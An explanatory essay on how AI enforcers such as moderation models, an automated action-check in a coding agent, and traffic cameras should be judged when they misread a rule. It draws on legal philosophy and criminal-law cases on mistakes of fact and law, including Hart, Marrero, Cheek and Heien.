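# How AI agents that enforce rules should be judged when they misread the rule

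## What does it mean for an AI enforcer to misread a rule?

An AI enforcer is an AI system that applies a rule to the conduct of others and acts on the result, by removing a post, blocking an action, suspending an account, issuing a fine or reporting someone. Companies and public bodies now run such systems on a large scale, and the systems make mistakes. Some mistakes are about what happened, as when a camera system mistakes a wallet for a phone. Others are misreadings, in which the system gets the events right but the rule wrong. A misreading is a belief about what a rule requires, permits or covers that the rule cannot reasonably support, or that whoever has authority to interpret the rule rejects. "Belief" here can mean just the interpretation on which the system's output rests, whether or not language models have beliefs in a fuller sense.

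For centuries, criminal law has dealt with people who act on wrong beliefs. It treats mistakes of fact (wrong beliefs about what happened or what the case contains) differently from mistakes of law (wrong beliefs about what the rule says or means). With some stretching, these terms also fit the rules of companies and online platforms, so a forum's house rule can count as "law". Few writers have applied these doctrines directly to AI enforcers, and much of that application still has to be justified.

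### Moderators, monitors and fines

Content moderators are the most familiar enforcers. On almost all major social media platforms, machine-learning classifiers make the first pass, while the remaining human moderators mostly handle edge cases and appeals or label training data (Neumann, Turk and colleagues, 2026, *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT*). Language models that take the written rules as input are newer to this work, and platforms do not yet widely let them run on their own.

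Other enforcers watch software, such as Claude Code, a programming agent made by the AI company Anthropic that runs commands on a user's machine. The user used to approve each command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an automated check that looks at each action before it runs and blocks those that seem irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the decisions go back to the user. The check has rules about which information is secret or sensitive and where it may go, so it also looks up whether code is going to a public or private destination. It could therefore mistake a private destination for a public one, or identify the destination correctly but treat as "sensitive" a file that nobody would call sensitive.

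Finally, public bodies use automated systems to find people who owe fines or debts to the state. In Queensland, roadside cameras with image-recognition software pick out drivers who seem to be holding a phone or not wearing a seatbelt. *Qld AI traffic cameras flagged over missing ethical checks* (iTnews) reports that the state issued 114,000 fines in 2024 after human review, and that the software had cut the number of cases needing that review by 98 percent. The Queensland Audit Office counts the human review among the programme's safeguards. A system like this is still an enforcer, even though it only reports people and leaves the penalty to someone else. Such a penalty can be wrong even when nobody has misread the rule. In *LA couple fights $293 AI bus lane ticket*, Silva (2026) reports on two drivers who say their dashcam video shows the car turning into a garage. They dispute whether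 they ever parked, which can be settled without interpreting the parking rule.

### From a written policy to a decision

Older moderation systems enforce a rule without processing its text. Their makers collect thousands of examples of safe and unsafe content, labelled under some policy, and train a classifier that infers a boundary from what the examples have in common. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) contrasts these classifiers with a language model that anyone can download and that takes both the text of a policy and the content to judge. The model writes out its reasoning about how the policy applies to the content, then gives a conclusion. The deployer, meaning the company or public body that puts the enforcer to work and gives it its rules, decides what to do about that conclusion. The deployer can change the rule by editing the text, without retraining the model. OpenAI's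 *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) offers ready-made policies, formatted as prompts for the same model, so a deployer need not write its own.

In *CoPE*, Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025) built a smaller model for the same job. It takes in a policy and a post and returns 0 or 1. The correct label for a post depends on the policy, so the training data paired the same posts with policies that contradicted one another, from very permissive to very strict. The model could therefore succeed only by following the policy's wording, not by recognising the sort of post that usually breaks rules.

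It makes sense to say that a system like this misread a policy, because it was given the policy's text and based its decision on an interpretation of it. This is more of a stretch for the older classifier, which had no policy text to interpret. Its decision boundary can be in the wrong place, but if anyone misread the policy, it was probably the people who labelled the examples.

An AI enforcer also has instructions other than the deployer's rule. Neumann and colleagues point to what engineers call the prompt stack, an order of priority in which instructions from the company that built the model rank above those of the business using it, which rank above the end user's. A forum's moderation policy is one layer of this stack, and the model is supposed to follow it only so far as it agrees with the layers above.

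### One removed post

Suppose a forum has the rule "No questions seeking professional advice" because its owners do not want members to rely on strangers when they need a doctor or a lawyer. An AI agent that enforces the rule removes the post "What is the strangest advice a doctor ever gave you?" The author wanted funny stories. At least four things could have led the agent to remove the post.

1. The poster wrote in Spanish, and the agent translated the post as "What would a doctor advise for these strange symptoms?" The agent had the rule right and the post wrong, which is a mistake of fact.
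2. The poster wrote in English and the agent processed every word correctly. But it read "advice" to cover stories about advice, so that a question counted as "seeking professional advice" whenever the answers would repeat something a doctor had said. This is a mistake of law.
3. The owners had written a different rule from the one they wanted: "Remove any question about advice from doctors, lawyers or other professionals." The agent applied it as it stood.
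4. Until last month the forum really did ban all talk of professional advice, stories included. The owners have since narrowed the rule, but nobody updated the agent's prompt, and the agent applied the old text correctly.

In both the translation case and the stories case, the poster sees that the post is gone and that a notice cites the advice rule. The cases differ in whether correcting the agent's understanding of the post would change its decision. Given a proper translation, the agent would have left the post up. In the stories case, the agent already understands the post correctly and still removes it.

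In the cases of the badly written rule and the outdated rule, the agent interpreted its instructions properly, and the mistake that affected the poster was the deployer's. The outdated rule fits this description slightly less well, because the agent was in a sense wrong about what the forum's rule says. But it read its prompt correctly, and only the owners could have added the new text to it.

### Who settles the correct reading?

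Calling the stories reading wrong assumes that there is a right one. The usual starting point is an example from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who imagined a rule that forbids taking a vehicle into a public park (*Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*, 1958). The rule plainly covers a car, but it is unclear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates or toy cars. Hart argued that general words must have "a core of settled meaning" if people are to communicate at all, and that around this core lies a penumbra of debatable cases, which share some features with the standard case and lack others. Deduction cannot settle these cases, so someone has to decide them and take responsibility for the decision.

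The forum's rule has a core and a margin too. "How much ibuprofen can I take with my blood pressure tablets?" is in the core. "Has anyone's doctor told them to stop taking statins before an operation?" is in the margin, because it asks for other people's stories but the person asking may well be about to act on them. Careful people could disagree about whether an agent should remove the statin post. The post about the strangest advice falls outside the rule on any ordinary reading, since seeking advice normally means wanting it for one's own use. A literalist could reply that the post does ask people to share professional advice.

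Better drafting reduces the number of unclear cases but does not eliminate them. Hart gave two reasons in *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961). Rule-makers cannot foresee every combination of facts, and they have not decided what they want in an unforeseen case until it arises. People who banned cars to keep a park quiet may never have thought about a child's electric toy car, in which case they had no intention about toy cars to discover. Defining "advice" in the agent's prompt would help with some posts but raise doubts about others, because definitions also consist of general words.

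Chakrabarti and colleagues took precise drafting close to its limit. They trained their model on policies that independent readers apply almost identically, and left out criteria that depend on inferring an author's intentions. The forum's rule depends on what the poster is seeking, so it would probably not have qualified. But Hart warns that rigid definitions decide future cases before anyone knows what they will involve. For example, the owners' badly written rule is easier to apply than the original, but it catches the wrong post.

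Hart thought the text of a rule was enough to settle the core cases. Lon Fuller disagreed, in an exchange that Schauer (2008) recounts in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*. Suppose a group of patriots wants to mount a working military truck as a war memorial in a park that bans vehicles. Fuller held that nobody can say whether the rule forbids this without asking what the rule is for. Schauer prefers another of Fuller's examples, in which a station bans sleeping to stop people from living there, and a passenger nods off while waiting for a late train. The passenger breaks the rule as worded but does nothing it was meant to prevent. Schauer thinks Fuller drew too strong a conclusion from such cases. The truck raises a question only because it is a vehicle, and a bed of poppies would not have raised one. Words have meaning apart from the purpose behind them, which leaves open what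 an official should do when the two conflict.

If the text governs, the agent read the forum's rule correctly and the owners wrote it badly. If the purpose governs, the agent misread it, because a rule against relying on strangers for medical help isn't meant to cover funny stories. For an AI enforcer, the text seems the better starting point. A deployer who wants the agent to depart from the plain words when they conflict with the purpose can say so in the prompt, and one who hasn't can hardly complain that the agent followed the words. Platforms already treat human moderators in much the same way. Chakrabarti and colleagues describe front-line policies as black-and-white codes for reviewers who are largely not allowed to use discretion. A bad enough result might still override this presumption in favor of the text. In *Riggs v. Palmer*, an 1889 New York case that Schauer also discusses,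 a man who had killed his grandfather was entitled to inherit from him under the plain words of the statute on wills, but the court refused to let him.

Settled practice can also determine what a rule means. Schauer notes that umpires in baseball's American and National Leagues used to call strikes differently, although both applied the same rulebook wording, and that an American League umpire who used the National League's strike would have been wrong. Two forums with identical advice rules could differ in the same way, if one has left doctor stories up for years and the other has always taken them down. A human moderator learns such habits by spending time in the forum, but an agent knows them only if someone supplies them, in the prompt or through past decisions. Neumann and colleagues fear that self-governing communities will lose this knowledge when an AI system applies the rules in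 place of volunteers, since the same words can mean different things in different communities.

An appeals body can have the final say on a rule and still get the rule wrong. *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism* illustrates this with the official scorer of a game. The scorer's ruling is final, and it counts even if the scorer records a run when the batsman never moved, but the scorer still has a duty to apply the scoring rule. If the score were simply whatever the scorer chose, it would be a different game, which Hart called "scorer's discretion". Hart did not deny that judges have discretion, as Shiner (2011) stresses in *Hart on Judicial Discretion*, but he held that they have less than the scorer in that game. The amount of discretion depends partly on the rule's wording. Shiner compares a parent who tells a child to go out and have fun with one who fixes the street, the hour and the phone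 calls home. The vaguer instruction gives the child more discretion. If the forum's rule were "Remove whatever seems unsuitable", an agent could make poor choices under it but could hardly misread it.

A reading can therefore fail because the rule's text cannot reasonably support it or because the authorised interpreter rejects it, and either can happen without the other. Suppose the forum's appeals team upholds the removal of the strangest-advice post. The post stays down, but the agent has still misread the rule, because the text cannot reasonably support its reading. If the team restores the statin post, the agent's reading was defensible, because the text could support it, but it is wrong for that forum from then on. An agent that removes the next such post after the ruling has been added to its prompt is much harder to defend than the agent that removed the first.

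The authorised interpreter of a rule depends on the kind of enforcer. A forum's owners write the rule, run the agent and usually hear the appeal, so their interpretation is close to final. A traffic authority doesn't have the final say, because a legislature wrote the rule and a court can overrule the authority's interpretation. For the check on Claude Code, Anthropic writes the general rules and an organisation can add its own prohibitions, so at least two parties might be asked what a rule was meant to cover.

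### Four terms from criminal law

A justification is a defence that the act was permissible in the circumstances. For example, someone who breaks down a neighbour's door to rescue a child from a fire has a justification.

An excuse is a defence that applies when an act was wrong but the actor is not to blame for it. If a rescuer breaks a door because of steam that anyone would have taken for smoke, the usual view is that the rescuer has an excuse.

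A mistake is honest if the person sincerely believed they were right, whether or not they had good grounds for that belief. A human moderator who read only the title of the advice rule and removed the doctor post, sincerely believing the rule covered it, made an honest mistake.

A reasonable mistake is one that a careful actor in the same position could also have made. For example, a moderator who removed the post because the forum's own help page wrongly listed doctor stories as forbidden probably made a reasonable mistake.

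## How does criminal law treat mistakes of fact and mistakes of law?

Most serious crimes require both an act and a state of mind, and a mistake of fact can mean that the state of mind is missing. Suppose a traveller at an airport picks up someone else's suitcase because it looks exactly like their own. The traveller meant to take that suitcase, but theft requires a purpose to deprive another person of property, and nobody has that purpose towards a suitcase they believe is theirs. The traveller needs no excuse, because the prosecution has failed to prove part of the crime.

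The *Model Penal Code*, a model statute that the American Law Institute published in 1962 and more than thirty states have drawn on, breaks this reasoning into steps. A court first divides the offence into elements, such as that the defendant took something and that it belonged to someone else. It then identifies the mental state the offence requires for the element the defendant was mistaken about, and asks whether someone who made that mistake could have had that mental state. The Code defines four mental states. People act knowingly as to a circumstance if they are aware of it, and purposely if they are aware of it or believe or hope that it exists. They are reckless if they consciously disregard a substantial and unjustifiable risk that it exists. They are negligent if they should have been aware of such a risk and their failure to notice it was a gross departure from reasonable care.

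The same mistake can defeat one charge but not another, depending on the mental state each crime requires. A traveller who takes someone else's suitcase by mistake, without glancing at the tag, lacks the purpose that theft requires, however careless that was. If recklessness were enough, the traveller would still have a defence unless they had noticed that the tag looked unfamiliar and taken the suitcase anyway. If negligence were enough, failing to check the tag might make them guilty.

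A person who is mistaken about the criminal law usually still has the mental state that the offence requires. A thief who believes that stealing from airports is legal still intends to take someone else's suitcase. Under the Code, the prosecution need not prove that the thief knew this was an offence unless the law makes that knowledge an element of the offence.

Other mistakes of law can clear the traveller of theft, though. Yaffe's *Excusing Mistakes of Law* (2009) mentions someone who thinks that anything abandoned for an hour has no owner. That is a mistake about property law, but a traveller who makes it has no purpose to deprive an owner, just as in the suitcase mix-up. In *The Mistaken Law of Mistakes of Law* (2024), the law professor Scott England traces this exception to the old law of larceny. In 1680 the judge Matthew Hale wrote that a man who seizes another's horse, thinking he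 has a title to it, commits a trespass and not a felony. Earlier courts had been harsher. In 1231 one ordered a man imprisoned who had entered land that he believed, on legal advice, to be his own.

### The tenant's floorboards

The English case *Regina v Smith* (1974) depended on the same kind of mistake. Smith installed stereo wiring in the conservatory of his rented London flat and, with the landlord's permission, put up roofing and wall panels and laid floorboards there. When he was leaving, he broke through the panels and boards to get the wiring back, doing £130 of damage. He told the police that nobody could charge him with smashing his own property, but the additions had legally become the landlord's.

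The *Criminal Damage Act 1971* makes it an offence to damage "property belonging to another" intentionally or recklessly. The Court of Appeal held that this mental state must apply to the property's ownership as well as to the damage. It quashed Smith's conviction because he honestly thought the boards were his, and so did not intend to damage anyone else's property. His belief did not have to be reasonable.

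Yaffe, who retells the case as a dispute over the wire itself, points out that Smith was wrong about property law when he thought the things were his, and about criminal law when he concluded that he could legally rip them out. Under the usual doctrine, only the mistake about property law helped him. If he had known that the boards belonged to the landlord but believed that tenants may lawfully damage a conservatory, he would have lost.

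### What section 2.04 says

Section 2.04 of the *Model Penal Code* has four parts.

1. A mistake of fact or law is a defence if it negates the mental state that an element of the offence requires, or if the law makes that state of mind a defence. The suitcase and the floorboards both come under this part.
2. People whose beliefs, if true, would have made them guilty of a different offence do not go free. The court can convict them, but only at the grade of the offence they would have committed had they been right.
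3. A belief that the conduct is not an offence is a defence in two situations. In one, the person did not know of the law and nobody had published it or otherwise made it reasonably available. In the other, the person reasonably relied on an official statement of the law that later turned out to be invalid or erroneous.
4. A defendant who claims non-publication or official reliance must prove it by a preponderance of the evidence.

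When a mistake negates an element of the crime, the burden is instead on the prosecution, England explains. It has to disprove the mistake beyond reasonable doubt, because the mental state is part of its own case. The Code's chief drafter, Herbert Wechsler, called this part of the section "almost tautological", but courts still misapply it. England reviewed the 25 states whose rules on mental states follow the Code most closely and concluded that the great majority depart from it on mistakes of law. Their courts often treat a mistake about an element, such as who owns something, as a mistake about whether the conduct is a crime.

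An official statement can be a statute, a court decision, an administrative order or permission, or an interpretation by the officer or body responsible for the law. Courts apply the defence narrowly. *§ 13.02 When Mistake-of-Law Is a Defense*, from Joshua Dressler's textbook on criminal law, gives the example of a former felon with an old-fashioned hunting rifle. The felon has a defence if their probation officer said they could have it, but not if a game and fisheries official said so, because that official has no authority to interpret the gun law. The defence exists partly because the threat of punishment can do little to deter someone whom the proper authority has told to go ahead. It is also obviously unfair for a government to prosecute what it authorised.

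Advice from a private lawyer doesn't excuse a mistake of law, a rule Dressler calls controversial. A person who asks a lawyer has surely done better than one who relies on their own untrained reading. It would be hard to decide which lawyers are good enough, but a jury could decide whether the defendant made reasonable efforts to get accurate advice.

### A corrections officer with a pistol

Julio Marrero was a guard at a federal prison in Connecticut. In 1977 police arrested him in a Manhattan social club for carrying a loaded pistol without a New York permit. New York exempted "peace officers" from the offence, and its definition of a peace officer included correction officers "of any state correction facility or of any penal correctional institution". Marrero took the second phrase to cover federal prisons. The first judge agreed and dismissed the charge. An appeal court reinstated it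 by three votes to two, so three of the six judges who had considered the exemption read it as Marrero did.

At trial, Marrero asked to raise a mistake-of-law defence. New York allows that defence when the mistake rests on "an official statement of the law", such as a statute, and Marrero said he had relied on the statute defining peace officers. In *People v. Marrero* (1987), the New York Court of Appeals rejected his argument by four votes to three. The majority held that the defence protects people who rely on a statute that actually permits their conduct but that a court later strikes down, not people who misunderstand a valid statute.

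The dissenters replied that, under the majority's reading, only someone who had read the law correctly could use a defence for mistakes of law. They also pointed out that the majority's limit came from the Model Penal Code's words "afterward determined to be invalid or erroneous", which New York's legislature had left out. The dissent seems to have the better case on the statute's wording, because the majority read into it a condition that the text does not contain.

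### Cheek's taxes and Lambert's registration

John Cheek, an airline pilot, stopped filing tax returns after attending seminars run by a group that rejected the federal income tax. He said he believed that wages were not income and that the tax laws were unconstitutional. The trial judge told the jury that an honest but unreasonable belief was no defence, and the jury convicted him.

In *Cheek v. United States* (1991), the defendant was charged with tax offences that required him to have acted "willfully", which earlier cases defined as intentionally violating a known legal duty. The U.S. Supreme Court held that someone who truly believes that the tax code doesn't cover wages does not know of the duty, however unreasonable the belief. Cheek's mistake about the law he was accused of breaking could therefore clear him, because Congress had made knowledge of that law part of the crime. The Court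 gave the complexity of tax law as the main reason for this special treatment. A jury can still treat a belief's unreasonableness as evidence that the defendant doesn't really hold it, and a second jury convicted Cheek.

Cheek's belief that the tax laws were unconstitutional was no defense. The Supreme Court reasoned that a person who holds this view knows what the code says and has decided that it is invalid. Cheek could have paid the tax and sued for a refund. Justice Scalia found it impossible to derive a distinction between misunderstanding a law and believing it invalid from the word "willfully", since a person who thinks a law is void does not think it imposes any duty. An AI enforcer could raise a similar difficulty if it interprets a forum's rule correctly but does not apply it because it wrongly concludes that the rule conflicts with higher-ranking instructions in its prompt.

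Virginia Lambert's case was about not knowing that a law existed. A Los Angeles ordinance required anyone with a felony conviction who stayed in the city for more than five days to register with the police. Lambert had a forgery conviction and had lived there for over seven years without registering. The trial court fined her $250 and put her on probation for three years. In *Lambert v. California* (1957), the U.S. Supreme Court reversed the conviction by five votes to four. The majority reasoned that her conduct was "wholly passive", that nothing about living in a city would prompt a person to ask about registration, and that no one had shown she probably knew of the duty.

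Justice Frankfurter, dissenting, thought convicting Lambert was no less fair than the many earlier convictions of people who had never heard of the regulations they broke. He predicted that the decision would be "a derelict on the waters of the law". The California Supreme Court later held the registration provisions unconstitutional, but *Lambert* has remained narrow. The decision would not have helped Marrero, because he was carrying a pistol and knew that New York had a gun law.

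### Germany's rule on unavoidable mistakes

German law is more generous about mistakes of law. Under section 17 of the Criminal Code, people who do not realise they are doing wrong act without guilt if they could not have avoided the mistake. If they could have avoided it, they are guilty, but the court may reduce the sentence. Mistakes of fact come under section 16, under which someone unaware of a fact that is an element of the offence does not act intentionally.

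Germany's Federal Court of Justice had adopted the idea behind section 17 by 1952, when it decided the case of a defence lawyer who threatened to abandon a client unless the client paid. The court expected people to think about whether their conduct was right and to make enquiries if they were in doubt. Unlike American courts, German courts can accept careful reliance on a competent and impartial lawyer as an excuse.

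A German court hearing Marrero's case would have asked whether better enquiries would have corrected his mistake. He said he had relied on fellow officers and teachers, and he could have asked people better qualified to answer. But a judge who studied the statute reached the same answer they did.

### Is the strict rule a good one?

Oliver Wendell Holmes gave the best-known argument for the strict rule in 1881. He admitted that many offenders could not have known the law, but held that excusing them "would be to encourage ignorance". The majority in *Marrero* agreed. Dan Kahan, in *Ignorance of Law Is an Excuse, But Only for the Virtuous* (1997), thought that excusing reasonable mistakes would encourage study more. Under the strict rule, a person who studies the law carefully and gets it wrong is no better off than one who never looked. If legislators mainly wanted people to study the law,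 they would excuse reasonable mistakes. Kahan suspected that the strict rule is instead meant to make people rely on ordinary morality, because those who learn exactly where a prohibition ends can exploit the gaps in it.

Kahan's reply to Holmes is persuasive but perhaps a little too strong, because studying the law still lowers the chance of breaking it. Strictness also gives people who are unsure of the law a reason to avoid conduct that might be illegal. Marrero, for example, could have left the pistol at home. Such caution is valuable when the doubtful conduct is carrying a loaded gun into a club, but much less so when people give up something harmless that the law permits.

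A second argument is that defendants could too easily make false claims of mistake. The legal philosopher John Austin worried that courts could not find out what a defendant had really believed about the law, and the New York Court of Appeals feared that the "wrongminded" would invent mistakes to put before a jury. The dissenting judges answered that courts already separate true claims from false ones in cases of duress, insanity and mistakes of fact. They also pointed to New Jersey, which in 1978 had adopted a broader defence for people who diligently use every available means to find out what the law requires and reach a conclusion that a prudent person would share. Nine years later, the dissenters could find no case that had interpreted it. The lack of cases is weak evidence about false claims, but it does count against the majority's prediction that there would be a great many of them.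 The Model Penal Code addresses the problem by putting the burden of proof on the defendant.

Jerome Hall, an American criminal law scholar, argued that excusing mistakes of law conflicts with the nature of law. Officials settle what legal rules mean, but a court that acquits people because they misunderstood the law treats the law as though it were what they believed. Hall's concern was that if courts excused enough mistakes, the law would come to mean whatever defendants thought it meant. Yaffe thinks George Fletcher, another criminal law theorist, has refuted this argument. An excuse concerns whether the person deserves blame and does not change the rule. *Marrero* illustrates this, because the appeal court had already decided that federal guards were not exempt. If a jury had then acquitted Marrero for his honest mistake, the next federal guard with a pistol would still have been breaking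 the law and would have had a weaker excuse.

None of these arguments is about whether people who misunderstand the law deserve punishment. The dissent in *Marrero* called them "unabashedly utilitarian", and Yaffe looks for an argument based on desert. He argues that someone with a false belief about the facts may be reasoning well from bad inputs, while someone with a false belief about what the law permits is often reasoning badly. This is because the belief about the law affects which considerations they count as reasons and how much weight they give them. The traveller with the wrong suitcase respects other people's property, unlike a thief who thinks that stealing from airports is fine. Yaffe's argument works well for theft but less well for regulatory offences. For example, we can learn very little about how Marrero weighs reasons from his view of what "any penal correctional institution"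 covers.

In *Ignorance of Law* (2016), Douglas Husak argues that the law should usually treat mistakes of law and mistakes of fact alike. For Husak, blame depends on how people respond to moral reasons as they see them, so people who don't realise that their conduct is wrong are less blameworthy than those who do. This implies that some people with terrible moral beliefs deserve less blame than most of us would want to give them. That is less of a problem when someone honestly misreads a technical rule, because a decent person could easily make the same mistake.

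### Where does fact end and law begin?

Under Yaffe's test, a belief is about the law if its truth depends on what the law is, and otherwise it is about the facts. But people do not always report the belief that caused their mistake. A traveller who takes the wrong suitcase and says "I thought it was mine" is stating a legal belief, since ownership depends on law, but the mistake came from the factual belief that this was the suitcase they had checked in.

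The *Model Penal Code* tries to avoid the problem by treating mistakes of fact and law alike whenever they concern an element of the offence. England gives the example of criminal trespass, which people commit only if they know that they have neither permission nor a legal right to be somewhere. Permission is largely a question of fact and a legal right is a question of law, but someone mistaken about either lacks the required knowledge. Courts must still separate mistakes about an element from mistakes about the offence itself. New Jersey Courts' *Ignorance or Mistake*, a model jury instruction, distinguishes them by whether the mistake was about "some external body of law" or about the standard in the criminal statute.

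Larry Alexander, a legal philosopher whose 1993 article England discusses, considers the distinction between fact and law untenable. He also objects that nobody can separate mistakes about "this law" from mistakes about "another law" without a theory of where one law ends and the next begins. *Marrero* shows the difficulty, because the gun offence was in New York's Penal Law but the definition that Marrero misread was in its Criminal Procedure Law. One could call that a mistake about another law, like Smith's, but the court treated it as a mistake about the offence, which imposed liability regardless of intent. Husak and another theorist, Kenneth Simons, accept that the line between fact and law can be hard to draw but think it is clear enough to keep.

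Alexander's problem could also arise on the forum with the rule "No questions seeking professional advice." Suppose a separate help page lists the occupations that count as professional, and the agent wrongly believes that herbalists are on the list. The agent seems to be wrong about something other than the advice rule. If the owners had put the list in the rule itself, the same belief would be a mistake about the rule. How we judge the agent should not depend much on where the owners put the list.

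The mistranslated post is a mistake of fact and the stories reading is a mistake of law, but the outdated prompt is harder to classify. The agent falsely believes that the forum bans stories, which is a belief about the law under Yaffe's test. But it believes this because nobody told it an ordinary fact, that the owners had edited the rule. The closest rule in criminal law is the Code's defence for breaking a law that was not made reasonably available. The case of the badly written rule is closest to official reliance, because the agent followed an authoritative text that its authors later disowned. The agent's position is much better than Marrero's, because the agent read the text correctly.

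### An agent with the whole rulebook

Most of the defendants in these cases were accused of breaking the rule they had misread. But an agent enforcing the advice rule does not break it by removing the doctor post, because the rule binds people who post on the forum. If the agent breaks anything, it breaks the owners' instruction to remove only posts that violate their rules. The advice rule is related to that instruction roughly as property law was related to the charge against Smith. By analogy with the Code, then, the agent's mistake is about a rule other than the one it is accused of breaking, and it would defeat an accusation of knowingly removing a permitted post. The Code's drafters took a similar view of arrests, and required knowledge of unlawfulness for one offence of restraint partly to protect police officers whose authority turned out to be defective.

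The maxim that ignorance of the law is no excuse therefore does not settle how to judge AI enforcers. Anyone who wants to hold them strictly to the correct reading of a rule has to rely on the reasons behind the maxim.

The incentive to learn the law mostly disappears for the agent itself, because prison cannot deter it and it needs no time to study the rules when a forum's entire rulebook can fit in its prompt. Strict treatment could still influence the deployer, who can reword a rule and test the agent on old posts before letting it remove new ones. The agent also has little room for an excuse like Lambert's, unless the deployer failed to supply the rule. Having the text does much less to prevent misreading. Marrero could also read the statute, and its words did not settle which prisons it covered.

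The worry about false claims is also different for an AI agent, which has no sentence to escape. Its deployer can run it again on the same post, or on fifty similar ones, to see whether it consistently treats stories as advice, which a court can't do with a defendant's mind. These tests aren't conclusive, because a model's output can vary between runs and its stated reasons may not be what produced the decision. The deployer may also have a motive to lie, since blaming a misreading looks better than admitting it wanted the posts removed.

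Hall's argument is stronger for an agent than it was for Marrero. One guard's misreading does not change New York's gun law, but if a single agent decides every case on a forum and removes doctor stories for a year, members will learn that the forum bans doctor stories, whatever the rule says. Fletcher's reply still applies, because the owners can restore the posts and announce the correct reading without blaming anyone. Hall's argument therefore supports only correcting the agent's reading.

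Yaffe's contrast between bad inputs and bad reasoning also matters in practice. The owners can learn little from one mistranslated post about how the agent will handle the next post in English, but an agent that reads the rule as covering stories will probably catch every doctor story that anyone posts. This is a reason to examine an agent's mistakes of law more closely, although a translation fault that affects all Spanish posts could do just as much damage.

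The main objection to the strict rule is that it punishes people who have done nothing blameworthy. That objection has little force if someone only corrects the agent's prompt. It applies again if the penalty falls on a human moderator who approved the removal, or on a forum owner who had good reason to trust the agent.

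## Are officials forgiven when they misread the law they enforce?

Marrero and Cheek misread laws that they had to obey themselves. A police officer who misreads a traffic law is closer to an AI enforcer, because the officer applies the law to other people, who suffer most of the harm from the mistake. Whether American law forgives the officer depends on what a court has to decide. The same misreading can leave a stop lawful, deprive the officer of a defence to a criminal charge, or have no effect on whether the officer pays damages.

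### One working brake light

On April 29, 2009, Sergeant Matt Darisse was watching traffic on a North Carolina highway when he saw a Ford Escort whose driver looked "very stiff and nervous". He followed the car for a few miles, then pulled it over because only its left brake light came on. He gave the driver, Maynor Vasquez, a warning ticket. By then Darisse was suspicious, because Vasquez seemed nervous, the car's owner was lying across the back seat, and the two men named different destinations. The owner, Nicholas Heien, agreed to a search, and the officers found cocaine in a duffle bag.

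The state charged Heien with attempted trafficking. He asked the trial court to exclude the cocaine, arguing that the stop was illegal. The court refused, and he pleaded guilty but kept his right to appeal that ruling.

North Carolina law required a car to have "a stop lamp on the rear of the vehicle", in the singular. The state's Court of Appeals concluded that one working brake light was enough, so Heien's car had complied with the law. But under the same subsection the stop lamp could be part of a unit with "one or more other rear lamps", and a nearby subsection required "all originally equipped rear lamps" to work. The word "other" implies that a stop lamp is a kind of rear lamp. If it is, a car built with two brake lights needs both to work. No appellate court in the state had interpreted the provision before, and even a judge who later sided with Heien called the one-light reading "surprising".

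The prosecutors did not contest that reading any further, so the higher courts assumed that Darisse had been wrong about the law and asked whether the stop could still be lawful. In *Heien v. North Carolina* (2014), eight of the nine U.S. Supreme Court justices held that it could.

The dispute was about whether prosecutors could use the cocaine as evidence. Nobody had accused Darisse of a crime or sued him. Many American courts admit evidence from an illegal search if the police acted in good faith, but North Carolina's did not, so using the cocaine depended on whether the stop was lawful.

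### The majority, the concurrence and the dissent

The Fourth Amendment to the U.S. Constitution forbids "unreasonable searches and seizures". A traffic stop is a seizure, and it requires reasonable suspicion, meaning a specific and objective basis for suspecting that this driver is breaking the law. Courts had long accepted that reasonable suspicion can rest on a mistake of fact. Chief Justice Roberts, writing for the majority, gave the example of an officer who stops someone for driving alone in a carpool lane and then finds two children asleep in the back. The stop is constitutional even though the driver broke no law.

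Roberts reasoned that suspicion combines an officer's understanding of the facts with an understanding of the law, and that a reasonable officer can be wrong about either. Either way, the officer stops someone whose conduct was legal. Roberts saw nothing in the Amendment's text that would allow one mistake and forbid the other.

He also relied on *Michigan v. DeFillippo* (1979), in which the Supreme Court upheld an arrest made under a city ordinance that a court struck down after the arrest. Justice Sotomayor, the only dissenter in *Heien*, replied that the officers in *DeFillippo* made no mistake, because they correctly applied an ordinance that was in force at the time. Darisse, by contrast, stopped a car for an offence that had never existed. Her distinction is persuasive, and it also applies to forum agents. An agent that enforces a rule its owners later withdraw resembles the officers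 in *DeFillippo*, while one that treats funny stories as "seeking professional advice" resembles Darisse at best.

The majority excused only objectively reasonable mistakes, so a court looks at the statute and ignores what the particular officer believed. Officers therefore gain nothing from a "sloppy study" of the law. A mistake about the Fourth Amendment itself, such as a belief that police may search without consent when they may not, does not qualify.

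Justice Kagan, joined by Justice Ginsburg, wanted a stricter limit. She would accept a misreading only if the statute is "genuinely ambiguous" and it takes "hard interpretive work" to show that the officer was wrong. A reasonable judge must be able to agree with the officer. Under her test, an officer cannot be excused for having no training in the law or for relying on an incorrect police memo. Kagan expected such cases to be "exceedingly rare", as lawyers for North Carolina and the federal government had conceded. But the majority did not need these two votes, so lower courts need not follow her limit.

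Sotomayor would have measured an officer's view of the facts against the law as it actually is. Courts give officers leeway about facts because officers are at the scene and have experience in judging what people are doing, but officers have no such advantage over judges in interpreting statutes. She asked why an innocent citizen should have to bear a stop whenever a law raises a question of interpretation. She also didn't think the police needed the leeway. All but one of the federal appeals courts that had squarely addressed the issue had refused to accept mistakes of law as grounds for a stop, and nobody had shown that policing suffered.

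### When the officer is the defendant

The Model Penal Code is stricter with an officer who faces a criminal charge. Suppose an officer wrestles a driver to the ground to make an arrest and is charged with assault. The usual defence is that the force was justified because the law permits force in making a lawful arrest. Section 3.09(1) withholds this justification if the officer wrongly believed the arrest was lawful because of ignorance or a mistake, even a reasonable one, about the criminal law or the law of arrest and search. An officer with a valid warrant who arrests the suspect's identical twin by mistake may still have the justification, but an officer who forcibly arrests someone for an offence that does not exist does not.

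The section also applies to private citizens who use force against conduct they wrongly think is illegal, so it does not favour officers. The law of civil wrongs was traditionally just as strict with officers. Logan (2024), in *The Harms of Heien*, quotes a 1965 restatement of that law that gives no protection to an officer who acts on a mistake of law, "however reasonably" the officer acted.

An officer who loses a justification defence is not automatically guilty, because prosecutors must still prove every element of the crime. An officer who misread the law of arrest might not be guilty of the Code's restraint offence, which requires knowing that the restraint is unlawful, but might still have no justification defence to an assault charge for the same arrest.

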